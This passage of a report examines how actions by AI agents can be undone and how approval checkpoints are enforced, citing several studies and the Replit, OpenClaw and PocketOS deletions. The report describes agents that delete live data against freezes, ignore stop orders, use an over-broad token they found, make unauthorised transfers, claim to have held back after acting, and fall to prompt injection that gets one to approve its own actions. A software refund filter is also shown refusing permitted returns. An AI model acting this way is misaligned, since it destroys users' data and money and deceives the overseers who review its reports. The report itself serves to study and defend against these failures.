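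| Credentials | Using an administrator's key to give a contractor access to a folder | R3 | The agent uses the key only to read a private log | R0 |

Small details can change the answer again. If a snapshot of the deleted file exists but only the IT department can restore it, the second condition fails and the deletion becomes R3. If the new code on the live website publishes customers' addresses, the deployment becomes R4, because restoring the old code doesn't undo the disclosure.

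A tool's name is therefore a poor guide to its class. Waghmare and Sufi first classify each tool by the worst thing it can do, and lower the class only when the details of a call match a narrowly defined safe form. They warn, for example, against treating every database command that begins with SELECT as harmless, because SELECT normally reads data but can also call functions that change it.

### How far to trust the labels

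Waghmare and Sufi applied their classes to 536 tools from 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP). They labelled 62.1% of the tools R0, 5.8% R1, 3.4% R2, 7.3% R3 and 21.5% R4. The R4 figure is a share of tools, each counted once however often agents use it and classed by its broadest effect, so it can't be compared directly with the 0.8% of calls that Anthropic judged irreversible. The labels are drafts, which the researchers wrote and audited with AI assistance.

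MCP already has a simpler system. Developers can attach four yes-or-no hints to a tool, indicating whether it only reads, whether its changes may be destructive, whether repeating the same call is safe, and whether it deals with the outside world. According to the standard's own blog, Model Context Protocol (2026), software should assume the worst about a tool without hints. It should also distrust hints from an untrusted server, because a tool described as read-only could still delete the user's files. Software most often uses the hints to decide whether to ask the user for confirmation.

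None of the hints covers whether an action can be undone, who can undo it or what undoing it requires. Waghmare and Sufi translated the hints into classes to compare them with the registry. A read-only tool became R0, and any other tool that deals with the outside world became R4. The remaining tools became R3 if their changes could be destructive and R1 if not. Of the 481 tools with usable hints, 363 got the same class from the hints as from the registry, and 118 (24.5%) got a different one.

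The hints were more cautious than the registry for 85 of those 118 tools and less cautious for 33. If a company required approval at R2 and above, switching from the registry to the hints would remove the approval step for 20 tools and add one for 41. The hints marked ten tools as read-only that the registry lists as irreversible. Some of the mismatch arises because the translation cannot produce R2. The comparison used the November 2025 revision of the standard, and the Model Context Protocol project published another in July 2026.

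The mismatch could come from errors in the registry rather than in the hints. The only human check of the registry gives some reason to doubt it. Sufi reviewed 150 of the tools, declined to rate two for lack of evidence, and agreed with the draft label for 75 of the other 148. He gave 67 a higher class and six a lower one. His review wasn't independent, because he is one of the paper's two authors and an AI system proposed the ratings for 139 of the tools, which he approved in batches.

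Sufi agreed with 51% of the labels overall. He agreed with 58 of the 68 labels at the two ends of the scale, R0 and R4, but with only 17 of the 80 in between. He kept only one of the 31 R1 tools in that class. The sample included every R1 and R2 tool, which lowers the overall figure. If each class's match rate held across the whole registry, about 74% of the labels would match.

It is much easier to agree that an action does nothing or can't be undone than to agree on how hard it is to undo. This matters most for R1 because, of the classes of actions that have effects, it is the only one the suggested policy lets an agent take without asking first or having a budget. Some of the disagreement came from differing assumptions about who might have seen a change and who could restore the earlier state. A company can answer those questions for its own systems, but the maintainers of a public registry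 have to guess.

### How a snapshot can erase a colleague's work

Suppose an agent saves a snapshot of a contract, then rewrites the first paragraph at 10:00. At 10:30, a lawyer adds a clause at the end. At 11:00, someone notices that the agent's paragraph is wrong and restores the snapshot. The paragraph is right again, but the lawyer's clause is gone, because the snapshot contains the whole file as it was before 10:00.

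Waghmare and Sufi used four versions of a text file to test three ways of undoing an agent's edit when someone may have changed the file since. The first method restored the whole snapshot from before the edit. This worked when nobody had changed the file since, but erased the later work every time somebody had. The second restored the snapshot only if the file hadn't changed since the agent's edit. It never erased later work, but when there was any, it left the agent's mistake in place for a person to fix. The third compared the snapshot, the agent's version and the current version. It removed the agent's edit and kept the later one when they were in different paragraphs, and left the file alone when both had changed the same line.

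Restoring the state from before the agent acted also reverses everything other people have done since. A better target is the state that would exist now if the agent hadn't acted. That state is harder to reach, and sometimes it is unclear what it would be, for instance if a lawyer wrote a clause in response to the agent's paragraph.

Tests with Git, a version-control program, produced similar failures. Git stores work as a series of saved changes called commits, and the documented way to undo a commit is to step back from the latest one. This worked for an ordinary commit. But if a colleague had made another commit in the meantime, the same command undid the colleague's commit and left the agent's in place, although the colleague's file stayed on the disk. If the agent had committed in the middle of a merge, which combines two lines of work, the command did not restore Git's record that the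 merge was under way. The registry had listed the commit tool as R1 without that exception.

In SQLite, a small database program, the agent created a table, a colleague added a row to it, and the undo deleted the table along with the colleague's row. A test that only compared the database before and after would have passed, because the database matched its original state. The database's own rollback command couldn't undo changes to existing rows, because the tool made them permanent before it returned. Restoring the old values worked if the harness had saved them first and checked that nobody had changed the row since.

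Whether closing a browser tab could be fully undone depended on the browser and the type of text field. Reopening the tab restored unsaved text in a plain text box in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari, and none of the three restored unsaved text in a rich text editor.

Waghmare and Sufi chose these cases to test particular claims, using made-up files and databases, and their Git and SQLite tests covered only six tools. The results show that an undo command isn't enough to make an action reversible, but they don't measure how often recovery fails in practice. The tests also didn't include people editing during the undo, which would probably make recovery harder.

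### Making actions reversible in advance

A company can often change an action's class before the agent takes it, most commonly by saving a snapshot, although a snapshot never lowers the class of a disclosure. IT Brew's *How reversible is an agentic mistake?* describes a product from the security company Rubrik that takes snapshots of files, databases and settings so users can reverse an agent's changes. *irredux*, a small open-source package for coding agents, takes a snapshot before the agent acts and asks the user only about actions that no snapshot could undo. In Waghmare and Sufi's scheme, a call keeps its original class unless the harness confirms the snapshot before the call runs.

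A snapshot also does little good if nobody knows about it. In July 2025, a Replit coding agent deleted entrepreneur Jason Lemkin's database and told him that he couldn't restore the data. According to IT Brew, the company's stored copies made the recovery possible. A person deciding how to respond to a deletion should check the backups rather than rely on the agent's account of them.

A program can save instructions for reversing a single change instead of copying everything. Avinash Rajeev of the consultancy PwC told IT Brew that critical tasks should run through fixed scripts, which can write an "undo file" containing the original state or the opposite operation. If a script disables 40 dormant accounts, the file lists those 40, so staff can re-enable them without touching accounts that someone else disabled for good reason. Reversing only the script's changes avoids some of the damage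 that restoring a whole snapshot can do.

Delayed sending gives people a chance to cancel messages before they go out. The software might hold each email as a private draft for ten minutes, but this only helps if someone checks the outbox in that time. If a person checks once an hour, only about one message in six will still be there. Similar delays can work for payments and publications, though every payment or publication will then be late.

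Soft deletion applies the same idea to data. The software hides a record and erases it only after a set period, such as 30 days. Until then, the agent or its user may be able to restore it. The protection fails if the agent can also erase hidden records permanently, or if nobody notices that the record is missing before the period ends. Soft deletion may also be unsuitable when the purpose is to destroy the data, for example because a customer has a legal right to have it erased.

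A related method is to keep new data apart from the old until someone has checked it. IT Brew reports that the consultant CJ Combs did this for a cleaning company whose agent might overwrite good records with bad ones. He added a second agent that collects new records in a temporary space. If it finds duplicates or signs of overwriting, it notifies an employee, who can undo the mistake. This could protect the records that determine what people are paid, but it takes some of the employee's attention.

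None of these methods can restore the earlier state once money or goods have changed hands. The remaining option is a compensating transaction, a second action that makes up for the first. Database engineers call a long task a "saga" if every step has a compensating step prepared in advance. If a later step fails, the software runs the compensating steps in reverse order.

Suppose an agent books a flight with a $50 cancellation fee and a hotel with free cancellation, then finds that the conference is full. It cancels both bookings and loses $50. If it had also bought a non-refundable train ticket for $120, it would have lost $170. An agent should therefore leave the steps it can't undo until the others have succeeded. In this case, it should have booked the conference place first, if it could cancel that for free.

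According to Waghmare and Sufi, Chang and Geng's *SagaLLM* (2025) applies this method to multi-agent planning and combines it with a persistent record of the context. *POLAR* (2026) records which tools reverse or compensate for others, and uses this to score how reversible a proposed call is. Both approaches depend on the compensating step still working when the agent needs it. A refund that was available when the agent booked may be unavailable the next day, so the harness has to track the refund's deadline as well as whether a refund exists.

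### Why rolling back the agent doesn't undo a payment

Many harnesses also save snapshots of the agent, including its conversation and its progress through the task, so that it can resume after a crash. Restoring a snapshot returns the agent to an earlier point but does not undo what the agent has done to the outside world. Devvret Rishi, who runs Rubrik's AI business, told IT Brew that bank transfers and other actions outside a company's control are more difficult to undo.

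Restoring the agent can make things worse by causing it to repeat an action. Suppose the harness saves the agent's state at 10:00, the agent pays a $4,200 invoice at 10:05, and the program crashes at 10:10. After the harness restores the 10:00 snapshot, the agent has no memory of the payment. It finds the invoice still listed as unpaid in its tasks and pays it again. An attacker who expects to receive the money might cause the crash on purpose.

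Zheng, Yang and colleagues' *ACRFence* (2026) addresses this kind of attack. As Waghmare and Sufi describe it, the system records irreversible effects and uses the record to limit what a restored agent can retry. The record must be stored outside the snapshot, or restoring the agent would erase it.

A bank can help by refusing to process two payments with the same reference number. This makes it safe to repeat an identical call, a property described by one of MCP's four hints. But a language model might write the call differently the second time. If the restored agent generates a new reference number or splits the invoice into two payments, the bank will treat these as new payments. The harness therefore needs to check whether the company has already paid the invoice, not just whether the same call was made before.

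## How does a system decide that a particular call needs a pause?

Something has to decide which calls to hold for a person, because knowing which actions are hard to undo doesn't stop an agent from taking them. Suppose a customer-service agent proposes a $300 refund. The simplest method is a fixed list, which pauses either every refund or none. The system could also compute a score, such as one that reflects how much of the money the company could get back, and pause the call if the score is too low. A second language model could read the call along with the conversation and judge whether a person should see it. The agent might also stop by itself and ask.

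A fixed list of calls that need a pause gives the same answer every time, whatever the customer writes. But it treats a $3 refund like a $3,000 one unless someone has written a rule about amounts. If the agent decides instead, it can use the whole conversation and may notice that the customer already got a refund last week, but the checkpoint is meant to guard against mistakes in the agent's own judgement.

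### A list with a judge for the doubtful cases

Lists work best for tools that do only one thing, and work poorly for web browsers, where a click can open a menu or buy a car. *Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes a Microsoft agent that deals with this by combining a list with a judge in a component called ActionGuard.

In ActionGuard, developers label each kind of action in advance as always, maybe or never irreversible. Uploading a file is "always" and needs the user's approval, while scrolling is "never" and runs at once. Clicking a button is "maybe", so ActionGuard sends it to a language model, which uses the proposed action and the task history to determine whether the user must approve it. The model is instructed to require approval if the action could affect safety, privacy or other people, if it would be complicated to undo, or if the model is unsure. For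 example, sending an email or making a purchase needs approval, but an ordinary web search doesn't.

This arrangement limits the damage a bad judgement can do. A malicious web page can't make the judge allow an upload, because uploads aren't sent to the judge. But if a developer wrongly labels an action "never", the judge can't catch the mistake.

Mozannar and colleagues tested the whole agent in 24 adversarial scenarios, such as fake browser updates and web pages with hidden instructions to leak private keys. None of the attacks worked with the default settings. When the researchers turned the protections off, hidden instructions got the agent to leak keys and to log in to its own interface and approve its own actions.

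The protections were clearly necessary, but it is hard to tell how much ActionGuard contributed. In 15 of the 24 scenarios, the agent rewrote its plan and waited for the user to approve the new one, which is a separate safeguard. The published results mention only three scenarios in which the agent asked permission for the risky action itself, and the sandbox made those actions fail even when the user approved them. In another scenario, the agent printed its system settings as instructed and leaked no keys only because the sandbox contained none. The tests therefore don't measure the judge's miss rate (the share of harmful actions it lets through) or its false-alarm rate (the share of acceptable actions it stops).

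A study of 12 people who tried the agent for an hour gives some idea of the false alarms. Six saw no need to approve adding an item to a shopping cart, because they considered it low-risk. Four specifically wanted to approve payments, and two preferred more requests than strictly necessary. Four wanted a third option besides yes and no.

### Scoring how well a call can be undone

*POLAR* replaces the judge with a calculation. For each tool that can change something, a person uses five kinds of relation to record in advance how its effects can be undone. Each entry has a weight *w* between 0 and 1 that represents that person's confidence in it.

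| Tier | Relation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| T1 | Another tool reverses the action exactly | *w* |
| T2 | The action can be reversed while a stated condition holds | *w* if the condition holds, otherwise 0 |
| T3 | Another tool makes up for the action at a known loss, such as a fee | *w* × (1 − loss) |
| T4 | The action uses up something irreplaceable, such as a single-use voucher | 0 |
| T5 | The action has an effect outside the system, such as sending an email | 0 |

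When the agent proposes a change, the software first works out the current state from the database and the calls the agent has already made. It then goes through the proposed calls from last to first and looks for a way to undo each one. If it finds a complete undo sequence, it scores every step and uses the lowest score for the whole sequence. The software refuses the change if that score is below 0.80 or if no complete sequence exists.

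Suppose an airline agent proposes to add a bag to a reservation and then move the passenger to a later flight. To undo this, the agent would move the passenger back and then remove the bag. With made-up weights, removing the bag is a T2 step whose condition holds, so it scores 0.99. Moving the passenger back is a T3 step with a weight of 0.95 and a loss of 0.10 for the difference in fare, so it scores 0.95 × (1 − 0.10) = 0.855. The sequence takes the lower score, 0.855, and the software allows it. If the loss were 0.20, the score would be 0.76 and the software would refuse. If the agent also proposed to email the passenger a voucher, the score would be 0.

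Scoring a plan by its weakest step makes sense when one irreversible action can ruin an otherwise harmless plan. But it ignores how many steps have a cost, so a plan that moves 40 passengers scores 0.855, the same as a plan that moves one, even though the larger plan could cost 40 times as much to reverse.

The score is also coarser than it seems. The 979 plans that the software approved in one set of runs had only four different scores: 1.00, 0.99, 0.855 and 0.81. In practice, the score works much like a detailed list with hand-chosen labels. The cutoff can also matter a great deal. In another set of runs, raising it from 0.80 to 0.85 reduced the share of airline decisions with at least one qualifying option from 36.6% to 17.6%, but made no difference for retail tasks.

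The main experiment used τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks for airlines, shops and phone companies. On airline tasks, the software raised the average reward by 0.11 to 0.18 points for the four weakest of the six models. Llama 3.1 8B improved from 0.29 to 0.47, while Qwen3.5-27B, the best of the six without the software, fell from 0.66 to 0.54. Across all three domains, reward improved in only 8 of 18 combinations of model and domain. The largest loss was in retail, where GPT-OSS-120B fell from 0.46 to 0.21.

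Some of the gains are also uncertain because many runs ended in errors. When the researchers compared only cases in which the runs with and without the software both finished, the airline gain for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite shrank from 0.109 to 0.067, and its confidence interval included zero.

Even a solid gain wouldn't show that the software prevented harm, because the reward measures whether the agent completed its task correctly. Stopping a $5,000 mistake earns no more than stopping a $5 one. The agent loses its reward when the software refuses a legitimate return, even though the customer would have been happy with the result. In retail, the software most often refused returns, exchanges and cancellations, which customers are often entitled to request. Nobody labelled the 1,745 refused calls as harmful or harmless, so we can't tell from their number how much harm the software prevented.

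One test suggests that the search for an undo sequence may explain none of the gains. The airline entries include no T1 relations, so a version that accepted only T1 refused nearly every change. It still gained 0.087 points, compared with 0.080 for the full version in the same tests. Presumably, refusing helped because the right outcome in some tasks was to leave the booking alone. A person can check the score's reason for each refusal, but so far there is no evidence that the score prevents more harm than a blanket refusal.

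The experiment also tested refusals rather than checkpoints. *POLAR* includes a version that asks the customer to confirm a low-scoring call, but the researchers report no comparison for it because their records conflict. This version checks for consent by searching the customer's last three messages for certain words, including "please", so a customer who wrote "could you please tell me the fee?" might count as having agreed to pay it.

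### Judging consequences from a tool's description

Writing entries by hand is slow, and an agent may discover new tools while working. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) instead uses a language model to classify each tool. The model reads the tool's name, description and accepted inputs, then labels what the tool does (such as spending, sending or deleting), what sensitive data it handles and whether it affects anyone else. The software stores these labels and applies the user's rules for them whenever the agent calls the tool. MCP's hints, by contrast, are supplied by the tool's developer.

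To test the classifier, three people independently labelled 120 tools, chosen to include ambiguous and high-stakes ones. Yan used 20 of them to refine the instructions and the other 100 for the test. On those 100, the classifier chose the same set of action labels as the human consensus 69.0% of the time and the same main action 90.0% of the time. For example, if a tool mainly sends messages but also spends money, leaving out "spend" would count as a mistake only under the first measure.

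Simpler methods did worse. Searching the names and descriptions of all 120 tools for words such as "delete" matched the full set of labels for 43.3% of tools and the main action for 78.3%. The classifier scored 72.5% and 90.0%, though the comparison slightly favours it because the 120 tools include 20 that Yan used to refine it.

Even at 90% main-action agreement, mistakes matter if the classifications decide whether an action needs a pause. Yan simulated forbidding each category of action in turn. The classifier let through 14% of the tools that the rule should have stopped, and stopped 4% of those it should have allowed. At that rate, if a company forbade all 50 of its tools that could send messages, about seven would still work.

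Referring uncertain cases to the user helped only a little. The share of forbidden tools that could run without review fell from 14% to 11%, while unnecessary interruptions rose from 4% to 7%. The classifier was uncertain enough to trigger a referral for only three of the 120 tools. It was also inconsistent on difficult tools. When Yan ran it ten times on each of ten hard cases, five got different action labels across runs, while ten clear cases kept the same labels in every run.

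The classifier doesn't use the details of a call, so a tool gets the same label whether it sends $5 or $50,000. Yan also didn't test it on tools with deliberately misleading descriptions, and concludes that it isn't reliable enough to be a security boundary by itself. It could still help sort a large collection of tools before a person checks the most important ones.

### Agreement on effects, disagreement on risk

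The three people who labelled tools for Yan agreed closely on action types, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.88, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance would produce. Kappa is a similar measure that also adjusts for chance. If two reviewers agree on 80% of calls and would agree on 60% by chance, their kappa is (0.80 − 0.60) / (1 − 0.60) = 0.5.

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, found much less agreement on whether actions were too risky to run without approval. Three simulated reviewers, which were language models told to be cautious, pragmatic or strict about compliance, judged 125 actions by coding agents. Many of the actions were deliberately difficult, and the reviewers' kappa was 0.52. The cautious and strict reviewers agreed fairly well, with a kappa of 0.71, but the pragmatic reviewer's kappa was only 0.42 with the cautious one and 0.47 with the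 strict one. The pragmatic reviewer considered 87 of the actions safe, compared with 45 for the cautious reviewer.

People can work out most of what a tool does from its description, and a shared set of definitions settles many of the remaining doubts. Whether a call is too risky also depends on how likely it is to go wrong, how bad that would be and how much risk the company is willing to accept. Suppose an agent wants to install a free software package. Two engineers may agree that the call downloads a stranger's code and runs it on the company's computer, but disagree about whether to allow it, and more facts about the tool wouldn't settle the disagreement. One would allow the call because the package is popular and the computer is only for testing, while the other would want to read the code first.

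The gap between 0.88 and 0.52 is only a rough measure of this difference, because Yan used people, Turan used language models, and the two studies covered different items. Turan's instructions were also meant to make the reviewers differ in how much risk they tolerated. Real colleagues at one company might agree more. But the same problem is likely to come up wherever a company asks a judge whether something is "risky" without saying how much risk is acceptable.

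This also affects how to measure a judge's accuracy. The majority view of Turan's simulated reviewers matched Turan's own labels for only 74% of the actions, so a judge that always agreed with the majority would be marked wrong about a quarter of the time. A company can reduce the problem by asking a model about effects, such as whether a call sends customer data outside the company, and deciding for itself which effects need approval.

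Turan also tested a guard that used fixed rules for clear cases and a language model for the rest, which gave each action a risk score from 0 to 100. No score threshold worked well on this difficult set. To catch every dangerous action, the guard also had to refer nearly every safe one to a person. A stronger model did slightly better, but even then the best policy was to let only a few actions through without review.

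That result depends partly on the penalties Turan chose. An unnecessary referral carried a penalty of 1 point, while letting through an action that the guard should have blocked carried a penalty of 50. If an action is either safe or very dangerous, these penalties justify letting it run only when the chance of danger is below 1/50, or 2%. If the penalty for the worse mistake were 5 points, the limit would be 20%. The threshold for a pause therefore depends on how harmful a company considers a missed dangerous action, and the company has to make that judgment however accurate its model is.

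### Agents that stop themselves

An agent that asks at the right moments could catch problems that nobody put on a list, such as contradictions in the user's instructions. In *AGENTABSTAIN*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used 263 pairs of tasks in simulated environments to test how well agents recognise when to ask.

The two tasks in each pair differ in only one detail, but the agent should carry out one and refuse or ask for clarification on the other. For example, one pair asks for a briefing on the approved 2024 draft of a law. In the version where the agent should stop, the file is labeled as the 2024 draft but the official register lists 2025. An agent gets credit for a pair only if it handles both versions correctly. Always acting or always refusing therefore scores 0%, and an agent that acts at random with probability *p* gets a pair right with probability *p*(1 − *p*), which is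 at most 25%.

The 17 models got 45.7% of pairs right on average. The best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 59.5%, and Claude Opus 4.7 got 59.4%. On average, models correctly handled 80.6% of the tasks they should carry out, but only 59.1% of those where they should stop. Models that were better at carrying out tasks weren't much better at recognising when to stop. Where the problem was the action's high stakes, scores for pairs ranged from 6.7% to 53.3%.

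The most important result for checkpoints is that agents weren't noticeably more careful when their actions would change something. They stopped correctly in 58.5% of tasks that involved changes, such as sending an email or deleting a file, and in 61.8% of information-only tasks. A company that relies on an agent to ask before irreversible actions is assuming that the agent treats those actions differently, which these agents mostly didn't do.

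The agents also didn't always stop when they noticed a problem. In 74% of the failures on tasks where the problem appeared only while the agent was working, the agent had seen the warning sign in a tool's output and carried on. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 made unauthorised $500 transfers after acknowledging that a required check was missing. Three models tried to transfer $5 million and failed only because the simulated account didn't have enough money.

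Sometimes the agent stopped too late. Seven models cancelled a flight before pointing out that the instructions for rebooking it were contradictory. Liu and colleagues call it "post-hoc abstention" when an agent takes the action and then claims to have held back. This happened in 2.6% of the runs where the agent should have stopped, but in about one in ten such runs for GPT-5.1 on tasks that involved changes. A user who trusted the agent's final message would have no reason to look for the damage. Tool call logs are therefore a better record of whether an agent stopped than its own report.

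These results have limits. Language models generated the tasks and judged the agents' final messages, although human reviewers considered 94% to 98% of a sample of the task pairs well designed. Each model attempted each task once, and the models date from May 2026 or earlier, so newer ones may do better. In 17.8% of the runs where the agent should have stopped, it did not take the action but neither refused nor asked for clarification. The scoring counted these runs as failures even though they did no harm.

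How often an agent asks also depends on its instructions. Mozannar and colleagues told their agent to try everything else before asking the user for help, to interrupt people as little as possible. They chose the wording through informal testing, and note that there is no clear record of the right moments to interrupt that an agent could learn from. Their instruction makes the agent ask when it is stuck, but an agent can be about to delete the wrong folder without being stuck.

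The information an agent gets from its tools also affects whether it pauses. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) examined what stops agents before they make irreversible changes to records. When a user wrongly said a folder was empty, earlier agents stopped about as often when a tool reported the number of files as when it listed them. But when the number showed only that a second record matched the request, most of those agents went ahead. The newest models looked for another record only when a tool signalled that there was one.

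Suppose a shop has two customers called Maria Lopez, and one asks the agent to cancel her order. If the search tool returns only the first match, the agent has no reason to suspect a mistake. Asking "Are you Maria Lopez?" wouldn't help, because both customers would say yes. The paper recommends that a search used for an irreversible change list every matching record, or check a detail such as the customer's street against the company's data. In a retail test, the street check let agents complete nearly as many tasks as when only one customer matched, provided the user was truthful and knew the street. A company can change its search tool this way without waiting for a model that asks better questions.

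## What makes a checkpoint binding, and what do incidents show?

A checkpoint is binding if the agent's tool call can't run without approval, whatever the model writes. Many users try to create a checkpoint by telling an agent to "confirm before acting", but this only adds text to the model's context. If the model still writes a call to delete a folder, the harness runs it unless the harness has a rule that blocks it.

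For *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), Zhong, Liao and colleagues collected 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files. They found that unfollowed instructions contributed to 56 of them. In 38 reports, the model ignored the instruction, and in 28, it no longer had the instruction; some involved both. A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, so the harness replaces the older part of a long session with a summary. This is called compaction, and the summary may leave out what the user said at the start. A better model might ignore fewer instructions, but it still couldn't follow one that the summary left out.

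Attackers can also override instructions. Prompt injection, where text in a file or web page makes an agent follow someone other than its user, contributed to 21 of the reports. Telling an agent to ask first is still worthwhile because it takes little effort and probably prevents some mistakes, but a company shouldn't count it as a checkpoint.

### What it takes to enforce a pause

The pause has to happen in software outside the model. This can be the harness or a separate program between the agent and its tools, such as the one Yan built to apply users' rules. If no rule matches a call or the classifier fails, Yan's program asks the user instead of running the call. Without that default, a fault in the checking software could remove the checkpoint without anyone noticing.

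The agent also shouldn't hold the credentials for the action. Suppose the harness stops the $4,200 invoice payment from the earlier example, but the agent can read a file containing the company's bank password. The agent could log in to the bank another way and make the payment without going through the harness. It is safer for the harness to keep the password and use it only after the reviewer approves. If the agent must hold a credential, it should allow as little as possible and expire soon.

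An approval should cover one exact call, including the payee, account number and amount. The harness can store the call that the reviewer saw and compare it with the one about to run. Tsipursky, in *An AI agent’s biometric approval needs an expiration clock*, imagines an employee who approves an agent's order for machinery after a face scan. Two minutes later, the agent finds a revised spreadsheet that increases the quantity and changes the delivery address. The scan still proves who she is, but she hasn't approved the revised order, so the software should cancel the approval and ask again.

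Comparing the text of the call isn't always enough. Zhong and colleagues point out that a request to run a setup script may look routine, but the script can contain any code. If someone changes the script after the approval, the call still looks the same. The harness would therefore have to record the script's contents and check them again before running it. Even then, the reviewer would know what they were approving only if they had read the script.

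Approvals should also work only once and expire soon. Otherwise, an agent could use Monday's approval to pay the same supplier again on Thursday, when the company may already be disputing the invoice. The expiry period starts when the reviewer approves, whereas the seven days in Cloudflare's example is how long the reviewer has to answer. Tsipursky gives five minutes as an example, which is plenty for a payment that the harness can send immediately. A software release planned for the weekend would need longer, or a second approval just before it goes out.

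Finally, the request should reach the approver through a channel the agent can't control, such as an app on the approver's phone. If the approval button is in a browser the agent operates, the agent may be able to press it. Microsoft's agent did this in tests by Mozannar and colleagues when its protections were off. The harness should also write the request from the stored call, because a model might describe a transfer to an unknown account as a routine invoice.

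### A precedent in payment law

EU banks already have to get approvals of this kind. When a customer starts an electronic payment, the bank normally has to apply "strong customer authentication", for example by asking for a password and a code from the customer's phone. The European Banking Authority (EBA) explains that for remote payments, such as those made online, the authentication must also be tied to a specific amount and payee, which is known as dynamic linking.

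Article 5 of Regulation 2018/389, on strong customer authentication, requires the bank to tell the customer the amount and the payee. The authentication code must be specific to both, and the code the bank accepts must correspond to what the customer originally agreed to.

Suppose an agent prepares a payment of €4,200 to a supplier, Brandt. The bank shows the customer those details and generates a code for that payment. If the agent then changes the amount to €42,000 or replaces Brandt with someone else, the code no longer matches and the bank can't accept it. The customer has to approve the new payment. Because the bank makes the comparison, the check applies whether the agent made a mistake, followed an attacker's instructions or lost track of the task.

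EBA's *Usage of SMS for dynamic linking* covers the familiar arrangement in which the bank texts the amount, the payee and a code to the customer's phone. For a person shopping on a laptop, the phone is a separate channel. But if the customer has given an agent access to their text messages, the agent may be able to read the code and enter it without the customer seeing the payment.

The rule is looser for batches, where the code must be specific to the total amount and the payees, according to the EBA. If a customer approves €1,000 for Brandt and €5,000 for another supplier, and the agent swaps the two amounts, the total and the payees stay the same, so on that wording the code would still match. A checkpoint for agents should therefore cover each payment in a batch. Software can check this easily, but it is hard for people because a batch file can contain thousands of account numbers.

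Dynamic linking ensures that the bank makes the payment the customer approved, but it doesn't stop fraudsters from persuading customers to approve payments. The EU's planned Payment Services Regulation would address some of these cases by requiring a bank to refund consumers tricked by someone impersonating that bank, and by extending checks of the payee's name to all credit transfers.

Legal 500's *EU PSD3/PSR* (2026) reports that the Council of the EU adopted its position on the new regulation in late October 2026. The European Parliament plans to vote on 14 December, according to The Paypers' *PSD3 and PSR clear ECON, fraud rules due from late 2028* (2026). Most of the package would not apply until late 2028 or 2029, so the current rule on dynamic linking should remain in use for some time.

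### Three deletions

A Replit agent deleted Jason Lemkin's database in July 2025, wiping data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. Fortune (2025) reports that the system was in a "code and action freeze", meant to prevent any changes to live systems, and that the agent had explicit instructions not to proceed without human approval.

No software enforced either order. The agent was working in development, where mistakes should be harmless, but it could still change the live database. Lemkin recovered the data. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said the company had begun automatically separating development databases from live ones and was working on a mode in which the agent can only plan. The separation matters more, because it protects the live data even if the agent ignores a freeze again.

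In February 2026, the AI agent OpenClaw deleted emails from the inbox of Summer Yue, a director of AI safety research at Meta. In her account, which Willison (2026) reproduces, she had asked the agent to suggest which emails to archive or delete, and not to act until she told it to. This had worked on a small test inbox, but her real one was large enough to trigger compaction, and she says the agent lost her instruction in the process. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that the agent deleted hundreds of emails.

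Yue noticed the problem but couldn't stop it from her phone. A screenshot shows her asking the agent at 6:00 pm what it was doing, then ordering it to stop at 6:01, 6:02 and 6:03 while it continued to run commands. She finally ran to the computer. Like her original instruction, her orders to stop were messages that worked only if the agent obeyed them. A stop button in the harness could have ended the run without the model's cooperation.

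Yue called it a "rookie mistake", according to Ahmed (2026) in *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'*. Her test showed that the agent followed the instruction in a short session, but not that anything would stop the agent in a long one. The task needed only permission to read emails, so a credential that couldn't delete them would have protected the inbox without any approvals. In the posts that Willison reproduces, Yue doesn't mention whether she got the emails back. The agent's commands referred to moving them to the trash, so she may have been able to restore at least some.

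The third deletion, on 24 April 2026, hit PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses. *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, by the company's founder, Crane, describes how a coding agent ran into a credentials problem while working in a staging environment, a copy of the system used for testing. The agent decided to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. It found an access token in a file unrelated to the task and used it to delete the live database, along with the snapshots stored in the same volume. According to Crane, the deletion took one call and nine seconds.

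PocketOS had created the token to manage web domains, but it also gave access to everything else in the account. Crane writes that Railway's tokens couldn't be restricted. Railway's Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, replies that narrower tokens existed, but concedes that the token creation process didn't make the choice obvious. Both have a stake in who gets blamed, but they agree that the agent found a token with far more access than its task required.

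None of the safeguards in place stopped this call. Written rules prohibited the agent from taking destructive actions, but Crane calls these rules "advisory, not enforcing". Railway's dashboard delayed deletions by 48 hours so that users could change their minds, but the agent used Railway's API, where the deletion took effect immediately.

Crane first restored a three-month-old backup. Railway later recovered all the data, but that couldn't undo the disruption to the rental businesses. On the Saturday after the deletion, customers arrived to collect cars and the businesses had no record of their bookings. Crane's team spent the day reconstructing the bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Railway has since applied the 48-hour delay to deletions through its API as well.

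A person might not have refused the deletion even if the harness had asked, because the call identified the volume only by a string of letters and numbers and didn't show that it held live data. The agent later wrote that it had assumed the deletion would affect only staging, and a hurried reviewer could easily have assumed the same. For the request to be useful, the harness would have needed to look up the volume and tell the reviewer that it contained the live database.

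Crane wants services to require a confirmation that an agent can't complete by itself. He suggests typing the volume's name, or approval by text message or email. Requiring the name would do little to stop an agent, because it could type the name itself. Approval by text or email would work better, but only if the agent can't access the messages.

### What 290 reports can and can't show

These three cases received a lot of attention, so they may not be typical. The collection by Zhong and colleagues is much broader, although it covers only damage to files and leaks from them. The reports date from February 2024 to March 2026 and involve 13 coding agents. Most (205) came from GitHub, a site where developers share code and report faults. The rest came from social media, product forums, blogs and a public database of software vulnerabilities.

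The researchers removed duplicates and cases in which the user had explicitly asked for the destructive action. This left 158 incidents with confirmed harm, 49 demonstrations of a possible attack and 83 weaknesses with no demonstrated harm. They developed their categories from reading 100 reports, had an AI agent label all 290, then reviewed and refined the results.

Problems with user review contributed to 105 of the reports. In 80 of these, actions ran without a real decision from the user, for example because they had turned on "YOLO mode", which lets the agent act without asking. In 31, the approval request didn't give the user enough information to judge the action. At least six reports involved both problems, since the two counts add up to 111.

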